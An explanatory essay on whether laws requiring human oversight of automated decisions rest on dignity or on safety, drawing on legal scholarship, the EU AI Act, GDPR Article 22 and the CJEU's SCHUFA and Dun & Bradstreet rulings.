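# Dignity and safety as reasons for legally required human oversight of AI

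## Two reasons for requiring a human, and how a law can reflect them

Many laws on automated systems require a person to make the decision, to reconsider it when someone objects, or to watch the system and be able to halt it. Any such rule is an oversight mandate. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point to more than forty government policies that contain one, and complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the human to do. The two most common answers are that people deserve judgment from another person, and that machines go wrong and someone has to be there when they do.

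Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who can explain the two missed payments on her record but has nobody to tell. She wants a person to listen and take responsibility for the decision, perhaps even if she suspects the answer will still be no. EU member states have had to give her something similar since 20 November 2026, the application date that EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) lists for the new consumer credit rules. When a lender uses automated processing to check creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, according to the text Lawplayer reproduces.

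Suppose that software running a power grid misreads a faulty sensor as a failed line and starts to disconnect a district. The software is not judging anyone, so the households about to lose power have no use for a hearing. They want an engineer in the control room to notice the mistake and stop the shutdown, and they would probably not mind if a second machine did that job equally well. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about software that optimises telecom networks, predicts sewer maintenance or saves energy, which they say has little direct bearing on anyone's dignity. They also give the example of missile defence, where the target is an object with no right to a human decision.

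The applicant's reason is the dignitary rationale, the view that people are entitled to be judged or heard by a human when a serious decision is made about them, whether or not this makes the decision more accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has such an entitlement. The households' reason is the safety rationale, the view that humans must oversee a system because they can detect its errors, correct them or stop it before it does harm. "Safety" in this sense covers more than blackouts and crashes, because wrongly refusing someone a benefit is also a harmful error.

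### Two distinctions inside one contrast

The loan and the grid are good illustrations but poor guides because they differ in two ways at once. They differ in whether the human matters in herself or for the results she brings about. They also differ in scope, since the bank's duty concerns one applicant's file and the grid operator's concerns a whole running system.

In *Binary Governance*, a study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Kaminski (2019) sorts the concerns behind regulating algorithms into dignitary concerns, justificatory concerns about whether the reasoning is legitimate, and instrumental concerns about error and bias. She argues that only individual rights can fully address the first two. She writes that instrumental concerns often lead to system-wide tools such as audits, technical requirements and oversight boards.

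This is generally true, but there are many exceptions. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. One person investigated and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. That person worked on a single file, as a loan officer would, and the work mattered because it got the answer right. An appeal that exists to correct errors is both individual and instrumental, so it belongs at neither pole.

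Michigan reached the same result on a larger scale. Its unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS flag people for fraud, send them questionnaires and start garnishing their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%, Crootof and colleagues report, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the accusation. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and 44% is still very high. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination because the automated system had made so many errors.

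There are also exceptions in the other direction. France bans automated decision-making in its courts, a rule that covers a whole institution but seems at least partly meant to protect dignity. And Kaminski herself expects the GDPR's individual rights to have some system-wide effect, once journalists and campaigners piece together what many separate people have learned about the same algorithm.

Vocabulary is no more reliable a guide. Scholars usually associate data protection law with the dignitary view, and the EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Yet its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" when it has a positive impact on outcomes. Neither definition mentions respect for the person, though the document does not offer a legal interpretation.

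### Nine jobs for the human

There are reasons besides dignity and safety for wanting a human involved. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human, and one person can fill more than one. The last column of the table shows how dignity and safety apply to these roles.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong outputs, adapt them to unusual circumstances, counter bias | Safety |
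| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | Safety |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Mainly dignitary |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Dignitary |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Neither |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something about automation | Neither |
| Friction | Slow the system down, or slow its adoption | Neither |
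| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Neither |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Neither |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will adjust the estimate. This correction makes the treatment safer, but it also treats the patient as a particular person with particular commitments. Giving reasons can also serve both dignity and safety. Someone who knows why her employer fired her can decide whether to accept the decision, and she can also spot any mistake in it.

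The dignitary role has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, having a human make the decision is enough to keep the person affected from being treated as an object. In the weak version, which Crootof and colleagues find "perhaps more palatable", the human must do something that helps, such as taking account of context or giving the person a chance to contest the outcome. The weak version is easier to believe, but a human who never listens does not satisfy it, and a machine that could process an objection and act on it might.

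Accountability fits neither the dignity rationale nor the safety rationale, because a person can take the blame without hearing anyone out or catching any errors. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors, after confusing navigation controls let the crew transfer steering without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. Still, *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) treats accountability, along with error correction and empathy, as one of three links between oversight and fairness.

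Friction comes closer to safety. A regulator worried about high-frequency trading could require a human to approve each trade, and the delay might well prevent harm even if the human noticed nothing. The safety rationale, however, depends on someone noticing a problem. Protecting jobs can work against safety if keeping doctors in the process leads to more injured patients.

The human's role determines what they need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs insight into the machine's decision but, according to Crootof and colleagues, no power to change it, while a scapegoat need only be present. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) describes the work of Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, who argues that the job should also suit human abilities. She says people are not great at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but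 can provide the "ear" that affected individuals have a right to.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers also describe a human as being "in" or "on" the loop, but they use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the phrases causally rather than spatially. A human is in the loop, a position they call a gate, if the system cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop, a position they call a switch, if that person can prevent, change or override a decision that the system would otherwise produce alone.

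If the human falls asleep, software that needs approval before it acts will do nothing, while software that allows thirty seconds for a veto will go ahead. An established scale of automation places these arrangements at levels five and six of a continuum, but Baum and Laux consider the human's role in them different in kind.

A clerk who must click "approve" on every file is in the loop even if she reads none of them, because the classification doesn't depend on diligence. But she is not overseeing anything, since oversight in their sense requires preparation and a real capacity to monitor and intervene. A well-placed switch can protect people better than a human in the loop, even though being in the loop sounds like the stronger safeguard.

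Switches also differ in timing. An operator at a dashboard can step in before a decision takes effect. A reviewer who reads the weekly logs can only change how the system behaves next time, and someone who sets limits in advance shapes what the system may do. One driver can hold several of these positions at once. Her car may need her confirmation to change lanes, choose a route she can override, and brake in an emergency too fast for her to intervene, though she may have adjusted the braking sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux see a risk in holding several positions at once, because a person who runs a process may lose the distance she needs to criticise it and may fall into automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

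The loan appeal fits this scheme awkwardly. The reviewer is on the loop, because the refusal stands unless she overrides it. But she acts after the decision has taken effect, like the reader of weekly logs, and on a single decision, like the operator at the dashboard. Baum and Laux built their scheme for people who supervise running systems, whereas the loan reviewer responds to a complaint.

### Three legal forms

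Lawmakers can write an oversight mandate in three main ways. The strictest is to require a prior human decision, which means that no decision takes effect until a human has made it. That person is said to be "in the loop". Michigan's commitment on fraud determinations is of this type, as is one clause of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Under that clause, an organisation that uses remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There is an exception for policing, migration and border control where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law.

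Under later human review, the machine's decision takes effect, and a human has to reconsider it only if the affected person asks. The loan applicant's right to human intervention works this way, as does the GDPR's right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

Monitoring and stopping is the third form: humans must watch a running system and be able to override or halt it. Most of Article 14 is of this kind. It calls for people who can follow the system's operation, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) puts the point neatly: the article does not require that a human be present, only that one be able to override. (These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.)

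A duty to monitor is better explained by safety than by dignity, because it gives the individual nobody to talk to. Requiring a prior human decision can serve either reason. A sentencing judge hears the defendant, which serves dignity, while the two people who verify a face match serve safety by catching false matches and need never meet the person matched. Later review can also serve either reason or both, since the reviewer may listen to the individual, correct errors, or do both.

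*Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (Goldenfein, 2026) instead classifies oversight by the human's place in an organisation, as final decision-maker, system operator or "supply chain input". This is useful for working out who controls the overseer and who ends up liable. It is less useful for working out what an affected person may demand, because none of the three categories depends on a request from that person.

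### Seven questions to put to a law

A law's form does not settle which reason lies behind it. Its details often do, and seven questions bring out most of them.

1. **What triggers the duty?** A dignitary duty should begin with a serious decision about someone; the GDPR speaks of "legal effects" or similarly significant ones. A safety duty should begin with the danger a system poses, even if it judges nobody.

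2. **Who can enforce it?** If the applicant has a claim to a hearing, she should be able to press it herself. A lapse in a grid control room is more naturally a matter for a regulator.

3. **When does the human act?** Huq argues that a right to a human decision turns on the timing of human involvement, rather than the bare fact of it. A grid operator who arrives after the blackout has failed, whereas a hearing can come after the refusal and still be a hearing.

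4. **What must the human be able to do?** Hearing someone out takes time and a willingness to reconsider. Catching a fault takes technical understanding and a control that works.

5. **Can the person waive it?** An applicant who prefers an instant answer from software could plausibly give up her own claim to a human. She cannot give up the grid operator on her neighbours' behalf.

6. **Would a more accurate machine end it?** On the safety rationale it would, once the human adds nothing. Crootof and colleagues think that dignity might justify keeping human judges in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. Huq examines four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision, finds none sufficient, and would typically offer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

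7. **What remedy follows a breach?** Suppose the software was right to refuse the loan, and no human ever heard the applicant. On the dignitary view the bank has wronged her and owes her a hearing, even if the refusal stands. On the safety view she has lost nothing, and the remedy is to repair the oversight before the software gets someone else's case wrong.

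## Arguments for and against a right to be judged by a person

Lawyers and philosophers have defended the dignity rationale in several ways. Some of their arguments support a right to have a human make the decision, while others support only a right to be heard by a human.

### The data shadow

When the European Commission proposed a rule on automated decisions in 1990, it warned that powerful institutions could decide about someone on the sole basis of her "data shadow", leaving her no way to influence them. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, reads a deeper worry into the phrase. A person's records are thin and often misleading, yet they threaten to displace her as the authority on who she is. He counts this as a threat to human dignity. Step by step, the argument is:

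1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. To decide something serious about a person from her data alone, giving her no part in the decision, is to treat her as a mere object.
3. Fully automated decisions do this.
4. So fully automated decisions wrong people, even when they are accurate.

The ban on treating people as objects comes from Kant, who held that we must never use a person merely as a means. German courts have given it legal force. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because it would have treated the passengers as objects and stripped them of their rights. Huq cites the case as an application of Kant's idea. But it is an awkward precedent for a right to a human decision, because the passengers would have been treated as objects even though a government minister would have given the order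 to fire.

It is also unclear whether deciding from data always objectifies people. An insurer who bases a customer's premium on her age and postcode treats her as a member of a group, whether an underwriter or a computer calculates the premium. Huq points out that states base seatbelt and vaccination rules on population-wide evidence, and that a machine can use facts about an individual while a human can rely on statistics.

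Huq does think individual evidence matters more when the state punishes people. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a belief that depends on what was on the screen. The owner, who is out and guesses from the odds, would believe it was blue whatever the screen showed. If the state punishes people based on the odds alone, their behaviour doesn't affect the verdict, so the threat of punishment gives them no reason to behave well. Huq thinks only the state has an interest in deterrence, so the person punished cannot complain on this ground. But someone who could not have avoided punishment by behaving differently surely has a complaint of her own. Her complaint is about the evidence, though, and a machine could use evidence that depends on what she did.

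The claim that automated decisions give people no part in the process was more plausible when Bygrave was writing. He foresaw computers that would draw on other organisations' databases and decide without asking the person anything. The objection is weaker against a system that asks for the person's side of the story and takes it into account. It is therefore strongest against profiling people without consulting them, whether software or a committee does it, and it supports a right to take part in the decision more clearly than a right to be judged by a person.

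### Presence, and what a person can supply

Anyone who argues from a right to take part in a decision to a right to be judged by a person has to explain what the person adds. The strong claim is that a human's presence is enough, because respecting someone includes recognising them as a person, and only another person can do that. On this view, a serious decision with no human involved is disrespectful. Bygrave comes close to this when he suggests that being judged by a machine can be an insult in itself, at least where people have no reason to expect it and the institution has no good justification.

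*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a case that gives the strong claim some support. A doctor, speaking by video on a robot's screen, told a hospital patient that he did not have long to live, and the patient's family were appalled. A human had made the judgment and a human delivered it, but the doctor was not in the room. Presence evidently matters to people, though the case concerns how to break bad news and is weak evidence about who should make decisions.

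Huq disputes the assumption that humans show more respect than machines do. A claimant in a busy welfare office may face a stranger who judges her in minutes, talks about her failings and perhaps dislikes her. Huq notes that people who used Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and he suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same way. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a similar reaction among users of Expensify, an app for expense claims, who were dismayed to learn that human workers were reading receipts they thought software was scanning.

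Defenders of a right to be judged by a person can reply that a machine doesn't show respect just because a contemptuous official fails to. This is true, but in saying so they concede that a human's presence isn't enough to show respect. The official must also behave decently, and it is hard to see why a contemptuous official would be better than no human at all.

The weak claim avoids this problem because the human's role is to provide voice, context and reasons. Whether a human is still needed depends on which of these a machine could provide.

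Reasons are probably the easiest thing for a machine to supply. Huq mentions software that explains the output of other software, perhaps better than a human reviewer could, and he observes that most defendants already find the criminal courts baffling. Taking context into account is not much harder, since a language model can now read a borrower's account of two missed payments and respond to it. And if a rule bars a loan after two missed payments, the borrower's illness is irrelevant whether a clerk or a computer applies the rule.

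Voice is more difficult because an applicant can get her words into a system and still doubt that anyone has heard them. Huq says that once she has an explanation, all that remains is a "raw and unreasoned need for a human interlocutor", which he thinks may be little more than an aesthetic preference. But most people would think something was missing from an automatic apology, even if it contained every word of a sincere one. A machine might be enough if being heard means only that the applicant's words can change the result. If it means being understood by someone, however, no improvement in the software's answers will be enough, and the weak claim depends on the strong one after all.

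Some people accept that a decision about them is correct but still want an exception. Huq points out that nobody can have a right to mercy, because it is discretionary. However, a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask someone who can grant one.

### Judges who could be defendants

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that equality requires judgment to be reversible, meaning that anyone with the power to judge others must be open to judgment in the same way. Jurors who convict a defendant meet this condition because they could one day stand trial before other jurors. On this view, software should not have the power to send people to prison or take their homes, because it cannot go to prison or lose a home itself.

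This argument does not depend on how accurate the machine is or on how anyone feels. It would still apply if the machine became more accurate, or if a defendant found a patient, courteous program more pleasant than a jury.

Many human judges also fail the test of reversibility. A citizen who decides deportation cases cannot be deported, and a well-paid housing official may never need public housing. A defender of the test could say that such officials are subject to the law in general, since they pay taxes and can be sued. But loosening the requirement this way makes it easier to reply that the legislators who approved the software and the engineers who built it are subject to the law too. Huq makes a related point when he says that automated decisions contain human reasons, which people put there at the design stage. Perhaps the best answer is that reversibility matters for judging one person,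 which is different from writing a rule for everyone.

The argument fits criminal trials much better than bank loans, where nobody expects the lender to have been a borrower. It also requires a human to judge the case, so someone who merely explains the computer's verdict would not satisfy it. A human who decides the case before the verdict takes effect would satisfy it. A reviewer who considers the case afresh might too, but only for people who ask for a review.

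### The argument from empathy

The writer Virginia Eubanks, whom Huq quotes, values the "social commitment to try to understand each other" and thinks that government is more likely to be biased without it. American administrative law leaves room for such an argument. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a hearing before they lose their benefits. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), however, courts have decided how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the errors that more procedure would prevent, and the cost to the government. An accurate, cheap computer does well on that test, which gives no weight to listening.

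The argument is that a government that upends someone's life owes that person care as well as accuracy. Care requires a human who can listen and acknowledge the person's predicament, so the government must make one available. The argument does not require a human to make the decision, and there is good reason not to, since human decisions can vary widely. According to a 2011 study, some judges in a single Social Security Administration office granted fewer than 10 per cent of disability claims and others more than 90 per cent. It might be better to let software decide, and to let officials spend their time with claimants instead of processing files.

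Huq disagrees, arguing that officials with more room for empathy also have more room for favouritism, and that Britain's National Health Service shows how much a state can do for people without relying on compassion in each encounter. Favouritism is less of a worry if the human only listens, but a claimant may reasonably question the use of a sympathetic listener when a computer has already made the decision.

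### Is the idea out of date?

Zarsky (2017) argues in *Incompatible* that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cannot be reconciled with big data analysis. A philosophical version of this complaint is that the dignity-based case for human judgment is left over from a time when dealing with a machine was strange. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising today may strike our children as sensible and mundane. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* predicts that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

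In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio read the GDPR as expressing the principle that human beings and their dignity outrank machines and economic efficiency. They open with a similar line about technology from a German constitution. Citing an old text is a weak answer to the charge of being out of date. But their principle can still be used in reply, because it is about priorities. Familiarity with machines does not refute it, since people can get used to being treated badly.

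How far the charge succeeds depends on the kind of wrong. Bygrave would give legal weight to a person's sense of insult only if a considerable number of other people thought it reasonable. An insult of that kind depends on convention, like failing to stand when a judge enters, and may disappear if the convention does. Surveys of how people feel about machine decisions are therefore relevant to claims of insult, but much less relevant to the argument from role-reversibility, which would be just as strong or weak in a society that had forgotten human judges.

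### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

Huq objects to human review mainly because he expects money and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Review is open to people the machine rightly refused, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors, as well as to those everyone has in mind, like Catherine Taylor, who was wrongly flagged by a background check. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a popular account of the argument, gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal the low grades their children deserved.

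Some invented numbers show how appeals could make things worse. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of those 100 appeal, and the reviewer puts 48 of them right. Another 200 people, rightly refused, also appeal, and 50 talk the reviewer round. There were 100 errors before the appeals and there are now 102. In general, if *w* wrongly refused people appeal and the reviewer reverses a share *c* of their cases, while *r* rightly refused people appeal and she reverses a share *m* of theirs, review reduces the total only if

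*w* × *c* > *r* × *m*.

Huq's real-world example is federal sentencing. After the Supreme Court stopped treating the sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. The guidelines were a very simple algorithm, and he thinks adding human discretion to them probably did more harm than good. He also considers allowing appeals only in borderline cases, but doubts this would solve the problem.

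One reply is that the formula counts all errors equally. If wrongly refusing someone a home is twice as bad as wrongly giving her one, the invented appeals do far more good than harm. (Huq would point out that homes are scarce, so the undeserving winner may be taking one from somebody else.)

Huq would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. He would also add requirements of due process, privacy and equality. Regulators and courts would examine how the whole system performs. Catherine Taylor would have a claim if the system was flawed, but not merely because it got her case wrong. Huq worries that correcting errors one at a time can delay fixing the system that produced them.

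This right is attractive to anyone who accepts the safety rationale, but someone who holds the dignitary rationale can object that it provides a better decision-making tool and still no person to talk to. Huq responds that American law rarely protects participation for its own sake, and that even a defendant who represents herself must do so within tight formal limits. But the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan holds that the law can claim citizens' allegiance only if it treats them as responsible participants, and Huq concedes that he may not have a complete answer to that.

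Huq also accepts that machines should not make decisions with a moral component, which rules out much of what happens at trials, though he would allow predictions about bail or reoffending. Solove and Matsumi (2024) would restrict machines much more. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle, and that relying on what can be counted changes the nature of the decision. Huq's division works for bail only if the sole question is how likely the defendant is to return. A judge may also have to decide what risk a free society should tolerate before it locks up someone who has not been convicted, and a prediction doesn't settle that.

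### When the law should keep humans out

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further than Huq, arguing that where AI outperforms people, the law should sometimes give individuals a right to demand it, impose a duty to use it, and even "prohibit human intervention". In her view, people in the current debate judge machines by their failures in absolute terms and forgive humans for much worse. She wants regulators to compare humans and machines on performance, reach, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability.

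Lobel's clearest example comes from aviation. Aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot. Lobel calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule, but the pilots are still in the cockpit, so it might be better described as a rule about whether the pilot or the autopilot controls the aircraft. The example also concerns safety, not judgments about people, and passengers have every reason to want the steadier flying that the autopilot provides.

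Lobel extends the argument to hiring, criminal justice and child welfare, but it is less secure there because people are being judged. One study she cites found that child-welfare software improved the work of the caseworkers who used it, which supports giving caseworkers the software but not replacing them with it. She also reports that patients will accept worse care to have a human decide, and she treats this as a sign of bias. Bias may explain some of it, but a patient who understands the odds and still prefers a doctor is not obviously confused, since she may care about who decides as well as about the outcome.

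Lobel's argument is stronger for criminal records. Many people with old convictions are entitled to clear them but never do, because the paperwork is too hard. Lobel endorses the legal scholar Colleen Chien's proposal that the state clear them automatically. No one needs a hearing to receive something they are already entitled to. A right based on dignity could sensibly apply only to refusals and penalties, leaving favourable decisions to the computer. Huq would warn that this skews the remaining errors in one direction. That is true, but a legislature might decide to accept it.

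### The clerk who cannot help

Officials reduced people to records long before they had computers. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a driver who tries to register a car and learns that her proof of insurance must be on paper. The clerk sympathises but has no authority to make an exception. If automated decisions are wrong because they reduce people to records, the clerk's decision seems wrong for the same reason.

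This is a good objection to the strong claim, since the clerk is clearly present. It is less effective against the weak claim, whose supporters can reply that both the clerk's office and the computer treat people badly, and that neither excuses the other. But they must then give up the idea that involving a human solves the problem, and say what that person has to be able to do.

*Strange Loops* separates two questions: whether a human has meaningful influence over a particular case, and whether a human appears to.

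| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to decide** | "Manifest humanity": a traditional trial | "Skeuomorphic humanity": the clerk who cannot make exceptions |
| **No human appears to decide** | "Faux automation": hidden workers who moderate social media posts | "Full automation": a lottery |

("Skeuomorphic" is a designer's word for a feature that survives as decoration, like the shutter click on a phone camera.)

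A content moderator whom users never see is a useful test of the arguments for a right to be judged by a person. Her own posts could be removed too, so she meets the requirement of role-reversibility, which is that a judge could be subject to the same kind of decision. But the user whose post she deletes gets no hearing, because he doesn't know she exists and cannot explain himself to her. He will probably blame an algorithm, although a person made the decision.

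The clerk can hear the driver out but has no power to say yes. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch. A human face, unlike a blank screen, suggests that a good argument or a sad story might work, so the driver makes her case to the clerk when she could have been looking for someone able to change the decision. The clerk's presence also misleads the public, who cannot debate whether to automate a decision if they think people are still making it.

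A human without power over a decision is not always an insult. A doctor who brings a fatal diagnosis cannot change it, and no patient thinks she has been tricked. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that a human can serve dignity in this way even when software has made the underlying judgment. The doctor differs from the clerk in what people are led to expect. The patient expects the doctor to tell her the diagnosis and stay with her, while people who go to the clerk expect the clerk to make a decision.

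An agency that wants software to decide claims and humans to listen should tell claimants this at the start. It should probably also let the listener send a case to someone who can reopen it. Otherwise, a claimant who tells the listener that the software has confused her with her sister will get sympathy but still lose her benefits.

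## The GDPR right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is probably the best-known legal right to a human decision. It descends from a French law of 1978 by way of Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) report in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that one scholar has compared it to Swiss cheese because its exceptions are so large.

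### The four paragraphs

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the article but does not bind them, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention. Such decisions often, but not always, involve profiling, which means using someone's data to evaluate her. A lender can profile applicants without breaching the article if a human uses the profile as one aid in making her own decision.

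Regulators and most scholars read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a ban, and the EU's Court of Justice has since agreed with them. An organisation can therefore breach it even if nobody complains, although the word "right" suggests that the person has to object first.

Paragraph 2 lifts the ban in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation.
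- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, and member states have chosen quite different ones. Recital 71 also includes an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 does not mention.

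Paragraph 4 bars organisations from using sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, in these automated decisions unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

Article 22 therefore provides for two forms of human involvement. The default is a prior human decision, and the exceptions replace it with later human review, at least where the organisation relies on a contract or consent. If a bank has a clerk decide every loan, Article 22 gives the applicant no right to speak to the clerk, and Lazcoz and de Hert point out that it doesn't even entitle her to know that the clerk exists. Oddly, if the bank replaces the clerk with an automated system under the contract exception, she gains a right to have a person hear her side.

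Paragraph 1 makes most sense to someone who thinks a human's presence itself shows respect, while paragraph 3 suits someone who thinks people need a voice. An applicant who mainly wants to be heard may do better under the exception than under the rule.

### How well the right fits the dignitary rationale

Much of Article 22 seems meant to protect dignity. The right belongs to the person the decision affects, and it depends on how much the decision matters to that person, not on how likely it is to be wrong. A bank that breaches Article 22 cannot defend itself by proving that its software was right about a customer, or that the software is right more often than its staff.

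The article also does not cover dangers that no single person could complain of. For example, it may not apply to a system that treats a million people slightly unfairly, because the effect on each of them is too small. In 2020, the Hague District Court decided campaigners' challenge to SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud, under the human right to private life. The court declined to say whether SyRI made automated decisions in the GDPR's sense, because the answer did not affect whether the legislation was lawful.

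The exceptions are harder to explain. If letting a machine decide about a person treats her as an object, it is strange that a phone company may do it because a contract requires a quick answer. It is stranger that a state may do it by passing a law, since people often have the most reason to fear the state's judgments.

Consent is easier to defend, since a claim that belongs to the applicant is one she can give up. Kantians tend to reply that nobody can sign away her own dignity. But that reply works only if a solely automated decision is degrading in itself. If the wrong lies in denying someone a hearing she wanted, her consent removes it. (The GDPR also requires consent to be freely given, which is doubtful when every lender in town uses the same software.)

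Paragraph 4 seems to concern discrimination more than objectification. Software that processes a patient's medical file can more easily penalise her for being ill than software that processes her bank statements, but it doesn't treat her any more like an object.

Under Recital 71, organisations that profile people should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the factors that make data inaccurate, minimise the risk of error and prevent discriminatory effects. These are safety aims, and an organisation could pursue all of them without involving a human in individual decisions. The drafters evidently had both dignity and safety in mind. They did not say which should prevail when software becomes more accurate than the people it replaces, but the binding text makes no exception for accuracy, so on that point it favours dignity.

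### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

For years, companies could easily avoid Article 22 by splitting the process between two firms. One calculated a score, the other acted on it, and each could say that it had not made an automated decision. The Court of Justice addressed this practice in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA,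 so the applicant sued. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The Court held that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned as follows:

1. "Decision" is a broad term that covers many acts capable of affecting a person, and working out a score can be one of them.
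2. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and it was automated.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score itself had a significant effect on the applicant.

The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand from SCHUFA the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The lender would owe her that information but usually wouldn't have it.

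Under the ruling, a lender does not avoid the rule by employing people to sign refusals if they always follow the score, because what matters is how the result was reached. This is much the same objection as the one to the clerk who cannot make exceptions. But the Court did not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score to do so "strongly". A lender that rejects nearly everyone with a low score is clearly covered, but it is unclear whether one that rejects six in ten of them is.

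The ruling may not place human review with the right organisation. SCHUFA's staff can correct a record that lists someone else's debt, so the ruling works well for catching errors, but they cannot grant a loan. An applicant who accepts that the records are accurate but wants to explain that illness caused two missed payments needs to speak to someone at the bank.

The ruling also leaves agencies with few exceptions to rely on. SCHUFA usually has no contract with the people it scores, and few of them would have a reason to consent, so the remaining exception is a law authorising the practice. The Court expressed serious doubts about whether the German provision on scoring was valid, but left the Wiesbaden court to decide.

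### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation has to contain

A person who wants to contest a score needs to know what produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found the customer's finances too weak. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had resisted giving it, and a court in Vienna asked how much the company had to disclose.

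The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

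Companies cannot refuse to explain an automated decision just by claiming trade secrecy. If they think the explanation would reveal a secret, they must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The Court found that national law may not replace this weighing with a general rule excluding access.

The Court tied explanation to the safeguards in Article 22 because people need it to express their view and contest the decision effectively. Explanation serves both safety and dignity. A customer who learns that a wrong address lowered her score can have it corrected, and one whose data are accurate at least learns why the company refused her. But the ruling does not require a human to give the explanation.

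### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Article 22 does not define "solely", but the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national regulators since replaced by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), interpreted it in guidelines revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so a company cannot avoid the ban just by having an employee click a button. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

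In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated.

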